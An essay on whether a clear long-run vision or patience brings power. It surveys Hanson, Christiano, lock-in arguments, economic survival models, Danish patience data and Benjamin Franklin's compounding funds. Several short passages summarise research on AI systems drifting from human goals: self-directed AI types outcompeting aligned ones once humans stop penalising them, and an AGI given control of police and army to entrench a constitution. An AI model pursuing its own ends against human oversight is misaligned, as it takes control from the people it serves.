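# Does a clear long-run vision bring power over the future?

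## The claim that long-run vision brings power, and how to test it

Some writers on the long-term future argue that power tends to pass to actors who know what future they want and can plan far ahead for it, even when rivals start with more money, people or weapons. These actors can be people, firms, states, political movements or AI systems. The argument borrows from economics, where people who save more end up owning more, and from evolutionary theory, where traits that help their bearers compete become common. If the argument is right, the goals of patient planners are a better guide to the distant future than today's distribution of wealth.

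The argument uses several words more narrowly than everyday speech does. A vision is a picture of a desired future that is definite enough for an actor to rank present choices by whether they lead towards it. A plan to abolish private ownership of factories is definite enough, but a wish for a better country is not, because almost any policy could serve it. A long view means both caring about distant outcomes and being able to plan effectively for them, and an actor can care without being able to plan, or the reverse. An actor's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when making present choices. Coherence is the degree to which one stable set of goals explains an actor's choices over time. Resources are the money, people, weapons, territory, computing power and other means that an actor holds at the start.

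Power is the ability to get one's way when others want something else. Influence over the future is harder to get, because it means changing later outcomes in the direction one intends. A party can have power without this influence if it seizes a state but the society it governs grows into something the party's founders never wanted.

The claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, of two actors with the same resources, the one with the clearer picture of its long-run goal will tend to gain more power. Even this needs evidence, because a fixed picture of the goal can make an actor miss a better opportunity. The strong form is that vision will outweigh resources, and that the actors with the clearest vision will dominate the future.

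### Hanson's argument from competition

The economist Robin Hanson made a case close to the strong form in a 2018 blog post, *Long Views Are Coming*. Hanson observes that organisms, genes and cultures have always competed to control the distant future, but almost entirely through behaviour aimed at the short term. Planning far ahead seems to be much harder than reacting well to present circumstances. Even so, planning horizons have lengthened. Predators and prey evolved brains that plan over a short part of a chase or fight, and human foragers planned little further. It took a lot of cultural selection to produce farmers who could plan over a year, saving grain to eat in winter and seed to sow in spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer or larger ones.

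Hanson expects selection to go on favouring longer horizons. Selection here means that actors with some trait grow in number or wealth because the trait helps them compete, whether or not anyone intends it. If competition lasts long enough, some competitors will both care about the distant future and plan well for it, and their advantage should eventually let them dominate. Hanson calls the date when this happens "Long View Day" and welcomes it because he thinks the world will then stop neglecting its future. Nobody has to organise the change, since every nation, religion, firm or family has its own reason to learn to plan further ahead than its rivals.

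The historical sequence is weak evidence for such a large prediction. It has four points, and at each one the longer horizon arrived together with other advantages, so we cannot tell how much the horizon itself contributed. The trend can also stall. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that selection among cultures has become weak, and that this has allowed a drift back to the habits of foragers, who by his own account hardly planned beyond the hunt. The forecast therefore depends heavily on its opening condition, that competition continues for long enough.

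Hanson's prediction also differs from the claim about vision. He suggests that one way to get organisations with long views would be to free some from tight human control and let selection reward those that plan best. He cites evolutionary finance, which studies what investment organisations would look like if they could reinvest all their assets and the fastest-growing ones won out. Such a fund would have a very long horizon but no picture of a desired society, so evidence that patience or planning brings power is not yet evidence that vision does.

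A later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, adds that a longer view forces an actor to pay more attention to its competitors. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art, fall in love and skip work and meals, as long as they avoid immediate dangers. A person who cares about the next decade has to eat, keep their friends and compete for jobs. A government concerned only with getting through a two-year pandemic need not worry much about heavy borrowing or missed schooling, but one that wants its nation to prosper for a century has to watch birth rates, debt, savings and institutions, and compare them with those of foreign rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably survive the year but may not survive the following decades.

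Hanson complains that self-described long-term thinkers mostly debate what they want and assume that someone will bring competition under control. A reader commenting on his post defends them, arguing that if strong competition leads to the same end whatever anyone does now, only futures with weak competition are worth planning for. But if Hanson is right, the further ahead an actor looks, the more of its choices competition determines. An actor could outlast its rivals by taking a long view but abandon most of its original aims along the way.

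### Christiano's argument from patience, and the replies

Carl Shulman had already proposed a way round that difficulty in *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012). Shulman imagines two civilisations that set out to settle the same empty region of space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Although the Locusts devote everything to expansion, the Eudaimonians can also expand at almost full speed if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range. The instructions for doing so would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. On Shulman's figures, they would set the Eudaimonians back a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of ten billion light-years.

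Shulman's answer works only if the reachable universe is limited, because in an endless race even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome. It also requires error-correcting copies, so that the goal does not mutate along the way. Hanson, commenting under the post, accepted the logic and added that the strategy takes "a lot of foresight and self-control".

Paul Christiano, now best known for work on AI alignment, made a general argument for the idea in 2013. If each generation creates the next according to its own values, the people who care most about what comes later will do most to shape it, and over many generations their values will crowd out the rest. Christiano wrote, "What natural selection selects for is patience", in a passage that Crawford (2024) quotes and then disputes in *Should we expect the future to be good?* Patience means giving later benefits nearly the same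 weight as present ones. Economists measure it by a discount factor, which is close to 1 for patient people. At 0.99 a year, a benefit due next year counts for 99% of the same benefit today. Christiano also expected people's long-term values to be fairly decent, and concluded that the future would probably be good.

Crawford restates the argument with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. Take a population with two groups. Let x be the share of people who care about the distant future, f the rate at which their values spread, and g the rate for everyone else. Then x changes at the rate

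x(1 − x)(f − g).

As long as f stays above g, x climbs towards 1, however small it was at the start. With f at 1.5 and g at 1 per year, a group that begins at 1% of the population reaches about 10% in five years and 60% in ten. A smaller edge works more slowly than Crawford's text suggests. With f at 1.1, the equation takes more than sixteen years to bring the group from 1% to 5%, while Crawford gives seven. Starting resources affect only how long the rise takes, so the model expresses the strong form of the claim, but this result depends entirely on the assumption that the edge never closes.

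Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care intensely about the future and have definite ideas of how the world should be. In one run, people with decent long-term values begin at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics begin at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and the remaining 98.8% spread at 1. The decent group rises to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford does not think any fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever, and sees no principled way to put probabilities on the rates. This is a serious objection to Christiano's optimism, but not to the idea that vision brings power, since the fanatics who win also have plenty of vision.

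Other parts of the reply do concern power. People who think carefully about the distant future know how uncertain the effects of drastic action are, and how unsure they are of their own values, so they hesitate where others act. People with short-term aims can also change the long run without meaning to, as Crawford says Donald Trump did by withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Even if only careful long-term thinkers shaped the future, they might not get what they wanted, for instance if they built powerful AI that did not share their values.

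*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that patient values may gain influence through saving and larger families. It adds that those values may be selfish or misguided, and that this kind of selection takes time. If people settle the major decisions soon, and those decisions last, patient values will not have had time to gain influence this way.

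### Four routes from vision to power

The arguments so far run together several ways in which a clear goal or a long view could turn into power.

Saving and compounding is the slowest way to gain power. An actor who consumes less and reinvests more than others owns a growing share of total wealth. After two centuries, an estate that grows at 4% a year is almost seven times as large as one of the same initial size that grows at 3%. Economists have a formal model of how this favours patient people.

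Foresight lets an actor acquire the land, technology or allies that will matter later while they are still easy to get. But the forecasts have to be right, and there are good reasons to doubt that long-range forecasts often are. Hanson blames incentives. A failed five-year plan can wreck a planner's career, but nobody may find out that a fifty-year plan was wrong until long after it has supported a comfortable one.

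A common vision makes it easier for many people or AI systems to coordinate, which means acting on a shared plan instead of working separately or against each other. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that when every member of a group wants the same outcome, they are no longer tempted to leave the work to others, though they may still fail to share information or to oversee the group's work.

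An actor can start with very little, because the people it persuades bring their own resources. Crawford observes that fanatical movements often spread fastest in a crisis, when they can offer a simple, emotionally compelling message and membership of a close-knit group.

These routes require different things. A saver needs patience but no picture of the future, while a movement that persuades people needs that picture but may not plan very far ahead.

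### The rival view: a future that nobody chose

Assadi doubts that anyone's vision has to prevail. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition between actors means that "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future need only differ greatly and lastingly from what the leading actors would have chosen, whether it is good or bad.

The rise of agriculture is Assadi's main example. Farming produced more food per unit of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. They tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years almost everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. Assadi argues that no one chose this change, so it was not really a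 mistake, although the scientist Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history.

In Hanson's sequence, the same event is the step from planning over a hunt to planning over a year, and both readings can be true. In this case, a longer planning horizon went with power, but not with a long-run vision or influence over the future. Farmers looked further ahead than foragers and took the land, but they did not picture a world of farmers and work towards it, and many of them were worse off in it.

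Competition also need not reward long horizons. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that during very rapid growth, actors who accept more risk may grow faster, so that selection favours the most reckless companies and countries. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) demonstrates on a small scale that selection can shape a population without any planning. Each run began with 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions each one received), and only the prompts passed from parent to offspring. No agent could strategise against the others. The populations still developed undesirable traits that nothing in the market directly rewarded. Arithmetic agents are very different from states and firms, but the experiment separates selection from intention, and the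 two are always mixed in history.

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack, which would let each group live as it liked. If competition is certain to decide the future without any of these, the probability that it does so is at least the chance that none appears. That chance is one in eight if each condition has even odds, supposing the others have failed. Assadi gives no estimate and concedes that deliberate choice has sometimes lasted for centuries, as with certain constitutions and the world religions. These cases may reflect unusual times. Technology now changes so quickly that selection rarely has time to eliminate disadvantaged institutions, and that protection would end if change slowed.

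### If goals could stop changing

No vision has so far kept its influence indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) attributes this to limits that technology might remove: people die, cannot fix their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their aims after they are gone. The essay focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

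If the strongest power in the world wanted to preserve a constitution, it could train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, give that AGI control over the police and the army, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As later systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether their goals had drifted. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court as the United States must now.

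Researchers call an event of this sort lock-in. It replaces real uncertainty about whose values will prevail in the long run with a narrow range of likely outcomes. It could happen in stages. A government that secured itself for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

If lock-in comes early, saving and compounding will have had little time to work, and much would depend on who has a definite vision, and enough power to impose it, when the technology arrives. But lock-in may not last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens to AI systems once humans can no longer penalise the ones that pursue their own ends. If people go on treating all AI systems alike, the types that share human goals decline on average relative to self-directed ones,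 and decline faster when more generations of AI pass within one human generation. Humans can slow or stop the decline only by continuing to reward the aligned types in particular, so in this model the goals people install in AI systems last only while something keeps favouring them.

### Five questions and a trap

A conquest, a bequest and a laboratory experiment have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

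1. What did the actor want, and how far ahead did it look? The best evidence comes from before the outcome, because people who have won tend to remember a clearer plan than they had.
2. What resources did it have beside those of its rivals? The strong form of the claim needs cases in which the actor with more vision had less of everything else.
3. What power did it gain?
4. Did the future it pictured come about? This separates influence over the future from power.
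5. What else could explain the result? Luck, disease, a rival's blunder or a change in technology may account for a victory. The connection may also run backwards, since an actor who already holds power securely can better afford to think about the next century.

Famous successes are especially misleading evidence because visionaries who failed are mostly forgotten, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. If a thousand movements with a detailed plan for society and a thousand without one try to take power, and ten of each succeed, the plans made no difference. But the 990 movements with plans that failed will have left little behind, and a historian who studies only the ten that succeeded will find a clear vision behind every victory.

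Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico and the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917 are fully exposed to this risk, since people remember them because they succeeded. The remedy is to look for the missing failures, especially rivals who had just as clear a vision and lost. Wealth records that cover a whole population and forecasts collected before the outcomes were known carry much less of this risk. A fifty-year plan that collapsed in the twentieth century is evidence against the idea that a long view already brings power, but it is little evidence against Hanson's prediction, because Hanson expects such plans to keep failing until planners have better reasons to get them right.

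## Patience and wealth: the economic model and the data

Of the ways a long view can bring power, economists have worked out saving and compounding in the most detail. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey ended *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper on how much a nation ought to save, with a page about families who differ in patience. He supposed that families last forever, that each discounts the future at its own constant rate, and that nobody can live on less than some minimum income or benefit from more than some maximum. He concluded that such an economy can reach equilibrium only with "a division of society into two classes", in which the thrifty families have everything they could want and the improvident ones live at bare subsistence.

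More than fifty years later, Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a sharper result for households that earn wages and can save but not borrow. If they differ only in patience, the most patient household owns all the capital once the economy has settled down, and everyone else lives on wages.

### Why the capital goes to the most patient

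A household with discount factor β can consume a unit of goods now or save it and have 1 + r units next year, where r is the return on capital. If its consumption is steady, it gains by saving more when β(1 + r) is above 1 and by spending its savings when β(1 + r) is below 1. A household with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore keeps saving as long as capital returns more than 1.01% a year, while one with a discount factor of 0.98 needs a return above 2.04%.

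Suppose capital returns 1.5%. The patient household saves and the impatient one spends what it has. As the patient household adds to the stock of capital, each new machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls. It stops falling at 1.01%, where the patient household no longer wants to save more. At that return the impatient household still prefers spending to saving, so it ends up with nothing. The outcome is the same however much wealth each household starts with.

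The proof relies on strong assumptions: households never die, their patience never changes, they foresee returns perfectly and they pay no taxes. Becker's result also describes an economy in a steady state. Later economists found versions of the model in which the economy never settles into one and impatient households do not lose their capital for good.

The ban on borrowing softens the outcome for the impatient, who lose their capital but keep their wages. Ramsey instead let people whose discount rate exceeds the interest rate borrow until they had only enough left to survive after paying interest. Neither model includes politics, so the owner of all the capital cannot use it to buy a newspaper or influence legislation, and the wage earners cannot vote to tax it. The models therefore predict who ends up with the capital, but not whether they can turn it into power.

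### The survival index

Ramsey's families know the future. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell, asked what happens when people also disagree about it. They were testing the market selection hypothesis, their name for the old idea that markets move wealth towards the people who make the best decisions. Milton Friedman had used a version of it in 1953 to argue that firms that fail to maximise profits will lose their resources to firms that do.

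Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when markets are complete, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who vanishes. Complete markets let people buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome, so any two people who disagree can bet against each other. The derivation is short for two people, Anna and Ben, who both have logarithmic utility, which means that consuming c is worth ln c to them and one more unit is worth 1/c.

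In each period one of several outcomes occurs, with fixed true probabilities. Anna plans in advance how much to consume after every possible history of outcomes. She buys consumption for each history up to the point where one more unit is worth its price to her:

β_A^t × P_A(history) / c_A = λ_A × price(history).

The left side is the value of an extra unit after t periods, discounted for the wait and weighted by the probability that Anna gives to that history. The number λ_A is fixed and reflects how rich she is at the start. Ben has an equation of the same form and faces the same price, so dividing one equation by the other removes the price:

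c_A / c_B = k × (β_A / β_B)^t × P_A(history) / P_B(history).

Here k is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. Now take logarithms and divide by t. The contribution of k shrinks towards zero as time passes, and by the law of large numbers each outcome s comes up about as often as its true probability, p_s, implies. In the long run,

(1/t) ln(c_A / c_B) → (ln β_A − D_A) − (ln β_B − D_B).

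D_A measures how far Anna's beliefs are from the truth. If she gives outcome s the probability a_s, then D_A is the sum over all outcomes of p_s ln(p_s / a_s). Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when her beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Each person's survival index is therefore ln β − D. If Anna's is higher, her consumption grows without limit relative to Ben's, and because total consumption is limited, his falls towards zero. The same index determines who survives among people with quite different attitudes to risk, provided that total resources stay within fixed bounds, according to Blume and Easley's survey of this research, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

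As in Crawford's model, starting resources have no effect on who wins in the end. But here, a person's picture of the future they want has no effect either. A person saving to build a cathedral and a person saving to buy yachts have the same index if they are equally patient and equally accurate.

### Two examples

Let Anna's discount factor be 0.99 and Ben's 0.98, and let both know the true probabilities. Anna's wealth relative to Ben's then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, in each period. If she starts with 1% of all wealth, Ben has 99 times as much, and she needs

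ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 453 periods

to reach half. After as long again she has 99%. If she had started with only 0.01%, she would have needed about 907 periods to reach half, so being a hundred times poorer merely doubles the wait.

Even so, if a period is a year, Anna would have had to start in the 1570s to catch up with Ben today. The wait depends heavily on the gap in their patience. If Ben's discount factor were 0.95, she would need only about 111 years.

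Now suppose a fair coin is tossed each period. Ben knows it is fair, while Anna believes heads has probability 0.6. With logarithmic utility, people divide their savings among the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, so Anna puts 60% of hers on heads and 40% on tails, and Ben splits his evenly. Her savings relative to his are multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. One head and one tail therefore multiply them by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Over the same two periods, her greater patience multiplies them by only about 1.02, which is too little to offset the loss.

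The divergence of Anna's beliefs is about 0.0204, which gives her an index of −0.0305. Ben's index is higher, at −0.0202, so he ends up with all the wealth. Even if Anna began with 99% of the wealth, her share would typically fall to 50% after about 448 tosses.

Caring about the future and seeing it clearly are thus separate advantages, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Anna's extra patience makes up for her error as long as she puts the probability of heads no higher than about 0.57. If she believed it was 0.55, she would still end up owning everything, and market prices would from then on reflect her mistaken view of the coin, because nobody else would have money to bet against it. So the eventual owner of everything may have a false picture of the world, as long as it is less costly than everyone else's faults.

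In *The Market Organism*, an early draft written for a central bank conference, Blume and Easley (2006) found that tying with the other leading contenders on the index does not guarantee survival when more than three outcomes are possible. A person whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' vanishes, while those with the most extreme beliefs survive. Each survivor consumes nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others.

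### Recklessness and learning

The index also bears on MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that rapid growth favours the reckless. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and every unit staked on the correct side returns two. A careful bettor who puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails gains an average of 4% per toss, while a reckless one who puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails gains 16%. But over many tosses, the careful bettor's wealth typically grows by about 2% each toss, while the reckless bettor's shrinks by about a quarter each toss.

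The average wealth of reckless people is high because a few of them have extraordinary runs of luck, and in any finite group those runs end. Blume and Easley use a model of this kind to refute the argument that overconfident traders can thrive as a group even though each of them probably fails. A reckless person may still win a short contest, especially if the winner can stop further competition.

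People have to learn the true probabilities, so how they learn also matters. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Blume and Easley found that, when everyone is equally patient, Bayesians whose set includes the truth drive out those who never learn it. Among the Bayesians who do learn it, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster, and even this small advantage is enough to drive out the rest eventually. With one unnecessary unknown, a learner's relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time, to about a hundredth after 10,000 periods.

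*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies markets where Bayesian investors compete with no-regret learners, a type of algorithm from computer science. Regret is how much more an investor's wealth would have grown with the best fixed portfolio, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner assumes nothing about how the world works and adjusts its portfolio so that its average regret per period goes to zero.

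A no-regret algorithm can still fail in competition, because an investor survives only if its total regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. If a Bayesian has a finite list of models that includes the true one, its expected total regret stays below a constant. The total regret of a good no-regret algorithm keeps growing, though only logarithmically with time, so the Bayesian drives it out.

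The result reverses if the true model is missing from the Bayesian's list. However small the error, the Bayesian's regret then grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner wins. Tiny random mistakes in the updating have the same effect. A single change in the true probabilities can also be disastrous, because by then the Bayesian may have almost ruled out the model that has just become correct.

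Easley and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is to keep a little weight on every model, so that none is ever ruled out. The second is to run a no-regret algorithm in the background and switch to it if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

These investors have beliefs but no visions, so the lesson applies to visions only by analogy. But a movement or firm that is certain how history works is much like the Bayesian with a short list. Its certainty lets it move faster than its open-minded rivals if it is right, but leaves it unable to recover from being wrong.

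### Where the result breaks down

The survival index depends on people being able to bet on their disagreements. Blume and Easley constructed an example in which they cannot. Two people can save only by buying the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One knows this, and the other believes that it triples. With the preferences in the example, the accurate person saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist, expecting a higher return, saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth relative to hers grows by half every period. From an equal start, the optimist is more than fifty times as rich after ten periods. If they could also bet on what the asset will return, the accurate person would win the optimist's money.

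A false but encouraging picture of the future can therefore make someone rich by getting them to save as a more patient person would. This is the closest the economic models come to showing that a vision helps, and the effect depends on the vision being wrong. Someone with an accurate picture makes no mistake by her own standards when she consumes more now, because she knows that saving earns less than the optimist thinks.

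Real markets are incomplete in this way, since nobody can buy a claim on most of what might happen in fifty years. Access to them is also unequal. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, studied markets where some people can trade fewer assets than others, and people with wrong beliefs may survive there too.

If the whole economy grows, people expect to be richer later and have less reason to save, especially if extra consumption quickly loses its value to them. Blume and Easley show that the index then needs another term, which depends on the growth rate and on how fast that value falls. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, and the value of an extra unit falls with the cube of Anna's consumption but only with the square of Ben's. Growth then lowers Anna's index by 0.02 a year relative to Ben's. Her discount factor of 0.99, against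 his 0.98, makes up only about half of that, so Ben wins although he is less patient and no better informed.

Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, extended the model to people who judge their consumption against a general standard of living. In a growing economy where people are fairly averse to risk, those who care most about keeping up are the ones who survive. Muraviev also found cases in which a person who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal as noise outlasts one who trusts it too much.

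Under logarithmic utility, people save the same share of their wealth whatever return they expect. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, used more flexible preferences and found that, for broad ranges of plausible parameter values, people with less accurate beliefs survive alongside the others or end up dominating them, even though everyone can bet on everything. The usual preferences use a single number for both how much a person dislikes risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one period to another. QuantEcon's lecture on the paper, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, identifies separating these two attitudes as the key to the result. Someone can then dislike risk and still save much more when they expect high returns.

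Taxes can also stop wealth from concentrating if the rate rises with wealth. Suppose capital returns 2.5% before tax. The household with a discount factor of 0.99 stops saving when the tax on its last unit of capital income reaches about 60%, and the household at 0.98 stops at about 18%. A tax schedule that rises from about 18% to about 60% as households get richer lets both keep capital indefinitely. A flat tax would leave the more patient household with the same advantage.

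Ramsey also worked out what happens when people die and care nothing for their heirs. Patient people save while they are young and spend their savings before they die, so each class of people holds a steady amount of capital and none ends up with all of it. Anna's 453 years would span about fifteen generations, and each would have to be as patient as she is, leave its wealth to its children and avoid dividing it among too many. Legal arrangements that outlive their founder, like the two-hundred-year trusts that Benjamin Franklin set up, are an attempt to avoid relying on heirs in this way.

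Even where selection works well, it may reward something nobody was aiming for. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms try to maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends, which is what economists usually think a firm should do for its owners. Such firms almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not try to maximise this value.

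### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best direct evidence on patient people comes from Denmark, where researchers can link experiments to official records of what people own. For *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues invited 27,613 people by letter to an online experiment in February 2015. All were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen at age seven. The analysis covers the 3,620 who completed the experiment.

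In each of five rounds, participants received ten blocks of points, worth real money, and could take each block after eight weeks or leave it until sixteen. Blocks left until the later date earned interest of 5% to 25%, depending on the round. A person's patience score was the average share of blocks they left. The wealth figures came from reports that banks, employers and pension companies make to the Danish tax authorities, so they did not depend on participants' memory or honesty.

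The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups by patience and ranked each person's wealth against that of others the same age. In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average six to seven percentiles higher than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same size, and the gap between people with the richest and poorest parents was about 15 percentiles. The most patient third had 215,000 kroner more wealth than the least patient third, roughly $33,000 at the time, or half the median person's wealth.

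About three quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained after the researchers allowed for 70 other factors, including income, education, school grades and parents' wealth. The association was close to zero among the poorest, as one would expect if impatience cannot make people any poorer once they have run out of savings and credit. At the 95th percentile of wealth, it was about three times as strong as the average.

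None of this proves that patience made people rich, because nobody can assign patience at random. Wealth might cause patience instead, since people with money in the bank can easily wait eight weeks for a little more. Epper and colleagues have a good partial answer. They used a survey in which 2,548 Danes born between 1952 and 1955 described their attitude to waiting at ages 18 to 21. The more patient ones were still richer three decades or more later. Their wealth in middle age is therefore unlikely to have produced their patience, though a comfortable childhood could have produced both. To address that possibility, I would rely more on the controls for parental wealth than on the early survey, but unmeasured differences in upbringing could still affect the result despite both.

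The experiment measured only people's willingness to wait an extra eight weeks. Taken literally, their choices imply that they discount the future by 39% to 51% a year on average, far more than any market rate of interest. If people saved according to those rates, the differences between individuals would have concentrated Danish wealth in a few hands within decades. The researchers therefore rank people by patience and don't rely on the rates themselves. A wealth gap of six or seven percentiles by middle age fits the first steps of Ramsey's process, but it is very far from one household owning everything.

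### Countries and companies

The same pattern appears between countries. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde et al., 2022) uses a survey that measured patience in representative samples from 76 countries. More patient populations have higher incomes per head, more capital, more education and higher productivity. The relationship also holds between regions of the same country and between individuals, but is much stronger between countries. One explanation is that patient people gain from living among other patient people, whose savings and schooling make everyone more productive.

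This is weaker evidence of causation than the Danish study. A country with stable courts and low inflation gives its people good reason to wait for a later reward, so prosperity and sound institutions may produce patience as easily as patience produces them. A high income per person also does not by itself give a country power over others, which depends on population and arms as well.

Flammer and Bansal (2017) came closer to an experiment in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49%, so chance largely decides which of the two adopts it. Comparing companies just above and just below 50% shows the effect of the change in incentives, without the usual worry that well-run firms both plan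 further ahead and earn more.

Companies that narrowly passed these proposals went on to have higher market value and better operating performance than those that narrowly rejected them. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and other stakeholders. Of the three studies, only this one can support a causal claim with any confidence, and strictly only for companies where the vote was close. It concerns pay schemes with horizons of a few years, and the gain was in the company's value to its shareholders, which can rise without the company taking anything from a larger rival.

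## Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year funds

Benjamin Franklin tried to use compound interest to make two gifts grow for two centuries after his death. In June 1789, aged 83, he added a codicil, or supplement, to his will that gave £1,000 to Boston, his birthplace, and £1,000 to Philadelphia, where he had made his fortune. Each city was to lend the money at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. In *Franklin's Will*, he explained that two friends had once lent him the money to set up as a printer, and that he wanted to help other young men in the same way.

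A borrower could take between £15 and £60. He had to repay a tenth of the loan each year, plus interest, and find two respectable citizens to act as sureties, who would pay if he did not. Unpaid managers would lend the repayments to new borrowers, so the fund would grow while it helped people. After a hundred years, each city would spend about three quarters of its fund on public works and keep lending the rest. After two hundred years, the city and its state would divide the whole fund and use it as they liked.

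Franklin had a vision for the funds as well as a long time horizon. He specified who could borrow and on what terms, and suggested piping water into Philadelphia from a particular creek. He had originally left £2,000 to make the Schuylkill river navigable, but decided that the sum was too small to achieve much and that work was unlikely to start for years. He revoked that gift and recommended that Philadelphia do the job a century later, when it would have £100,000 to spend.

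### The arithmetic

At 5%, £1,000 grows in a hundred years to

£1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ £131,500.

Franklin wrote £131,000. Once the city had spent £100,000, the other £31,000 would grow by the same factor in the second century, to

£31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000.

According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), a ruling that recounts the history of the Boston fund, the city received its £1,000 in 1791 as $4,444.44. In dollars, then, Franklin expected each fund to reach about $582,000 and later $18 million. The share for public works, 100/131 of the total, came to $298,602 in July 1891, so Boston's whole fund must have held about $391,000. That implies yearly growth of

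(391,000 / 4,444)^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 4.6%.

Philadelphia had only about $100,000 in 1890, according to HistoryNet, which works out at 3.2% a year.

Both cities divided their funds late. Boston kept about $102,000 in trust in 1894, and the trust held $4,646,613 after it expired in June 1991, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). Philadelphia had $172,350 in 1907 and gave $133,076 of it to the Franklin Institute, which now runs a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so grew to about $2 million by 1990, according to *The Last Page*.

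| | Franklin's plan for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After about 45 years | $39,800 | $24,300 | about $16,200 |
| After about 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | about $100,000 |
| Kept for the second century | $138,000 | $102,000 | $39,000 |
| After about 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | about $2 million |
| Yearly growth, first century | 5% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
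| Yearly growth after the division | 5% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

Small differences in the rate of return caused most of the shortfall. In the first century, Boston's fund fell short of the 5% a year Franklin assumed by less than half a percentage point, and it ended with a third less than he expected. In the second century, a shortfall of one percentage point reduced the final sum by about 60%.

Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, reported the historian Whitfield Bell's view that Boston had more money because it invested more wisely. That explains only the first century. If nobody added to what Philadelphia kept in 1907, its money then grew faster than Boston's but never made up for the poor start.

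### Bad debts and missing apprentices

Philadelphia's managers lent the money but often failed to collect it. In 1837 a city council committee found that 112 tradesmen held the fund's money and that 109 of them had broken the terms. Nineteen had never paid anything, although some had borrowed as much as 34 years earlier. The time limit for suing might have passed on 58 of the loans. The committee used the $16,192 that had come in over the previous ten years as a rough estimate of the fund's real value. It thought that with careful management the fund would have held nearly $40,000.

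Boston's borrowers were not much more reliable. Sureties had to repay, in whole or in part, at least 50 of the 91 loans made between 1811 and 1836. People became reluctant to stand surety, and by the 1830s the fund was making about one loan a year. But Boston put its idle money in the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, which paid about 5⅓%. The fund's treasurer, William Minot, admitted that nobody had taken much care to build it up until about twenty years before. In 1836 the fund held roughly three fifths of what Franklin's plan required, and by 1891 it held two thirds. It grew faster than Franklin's 5% once Boston had largely stopped making the loans to tradesmen that he had asked for.

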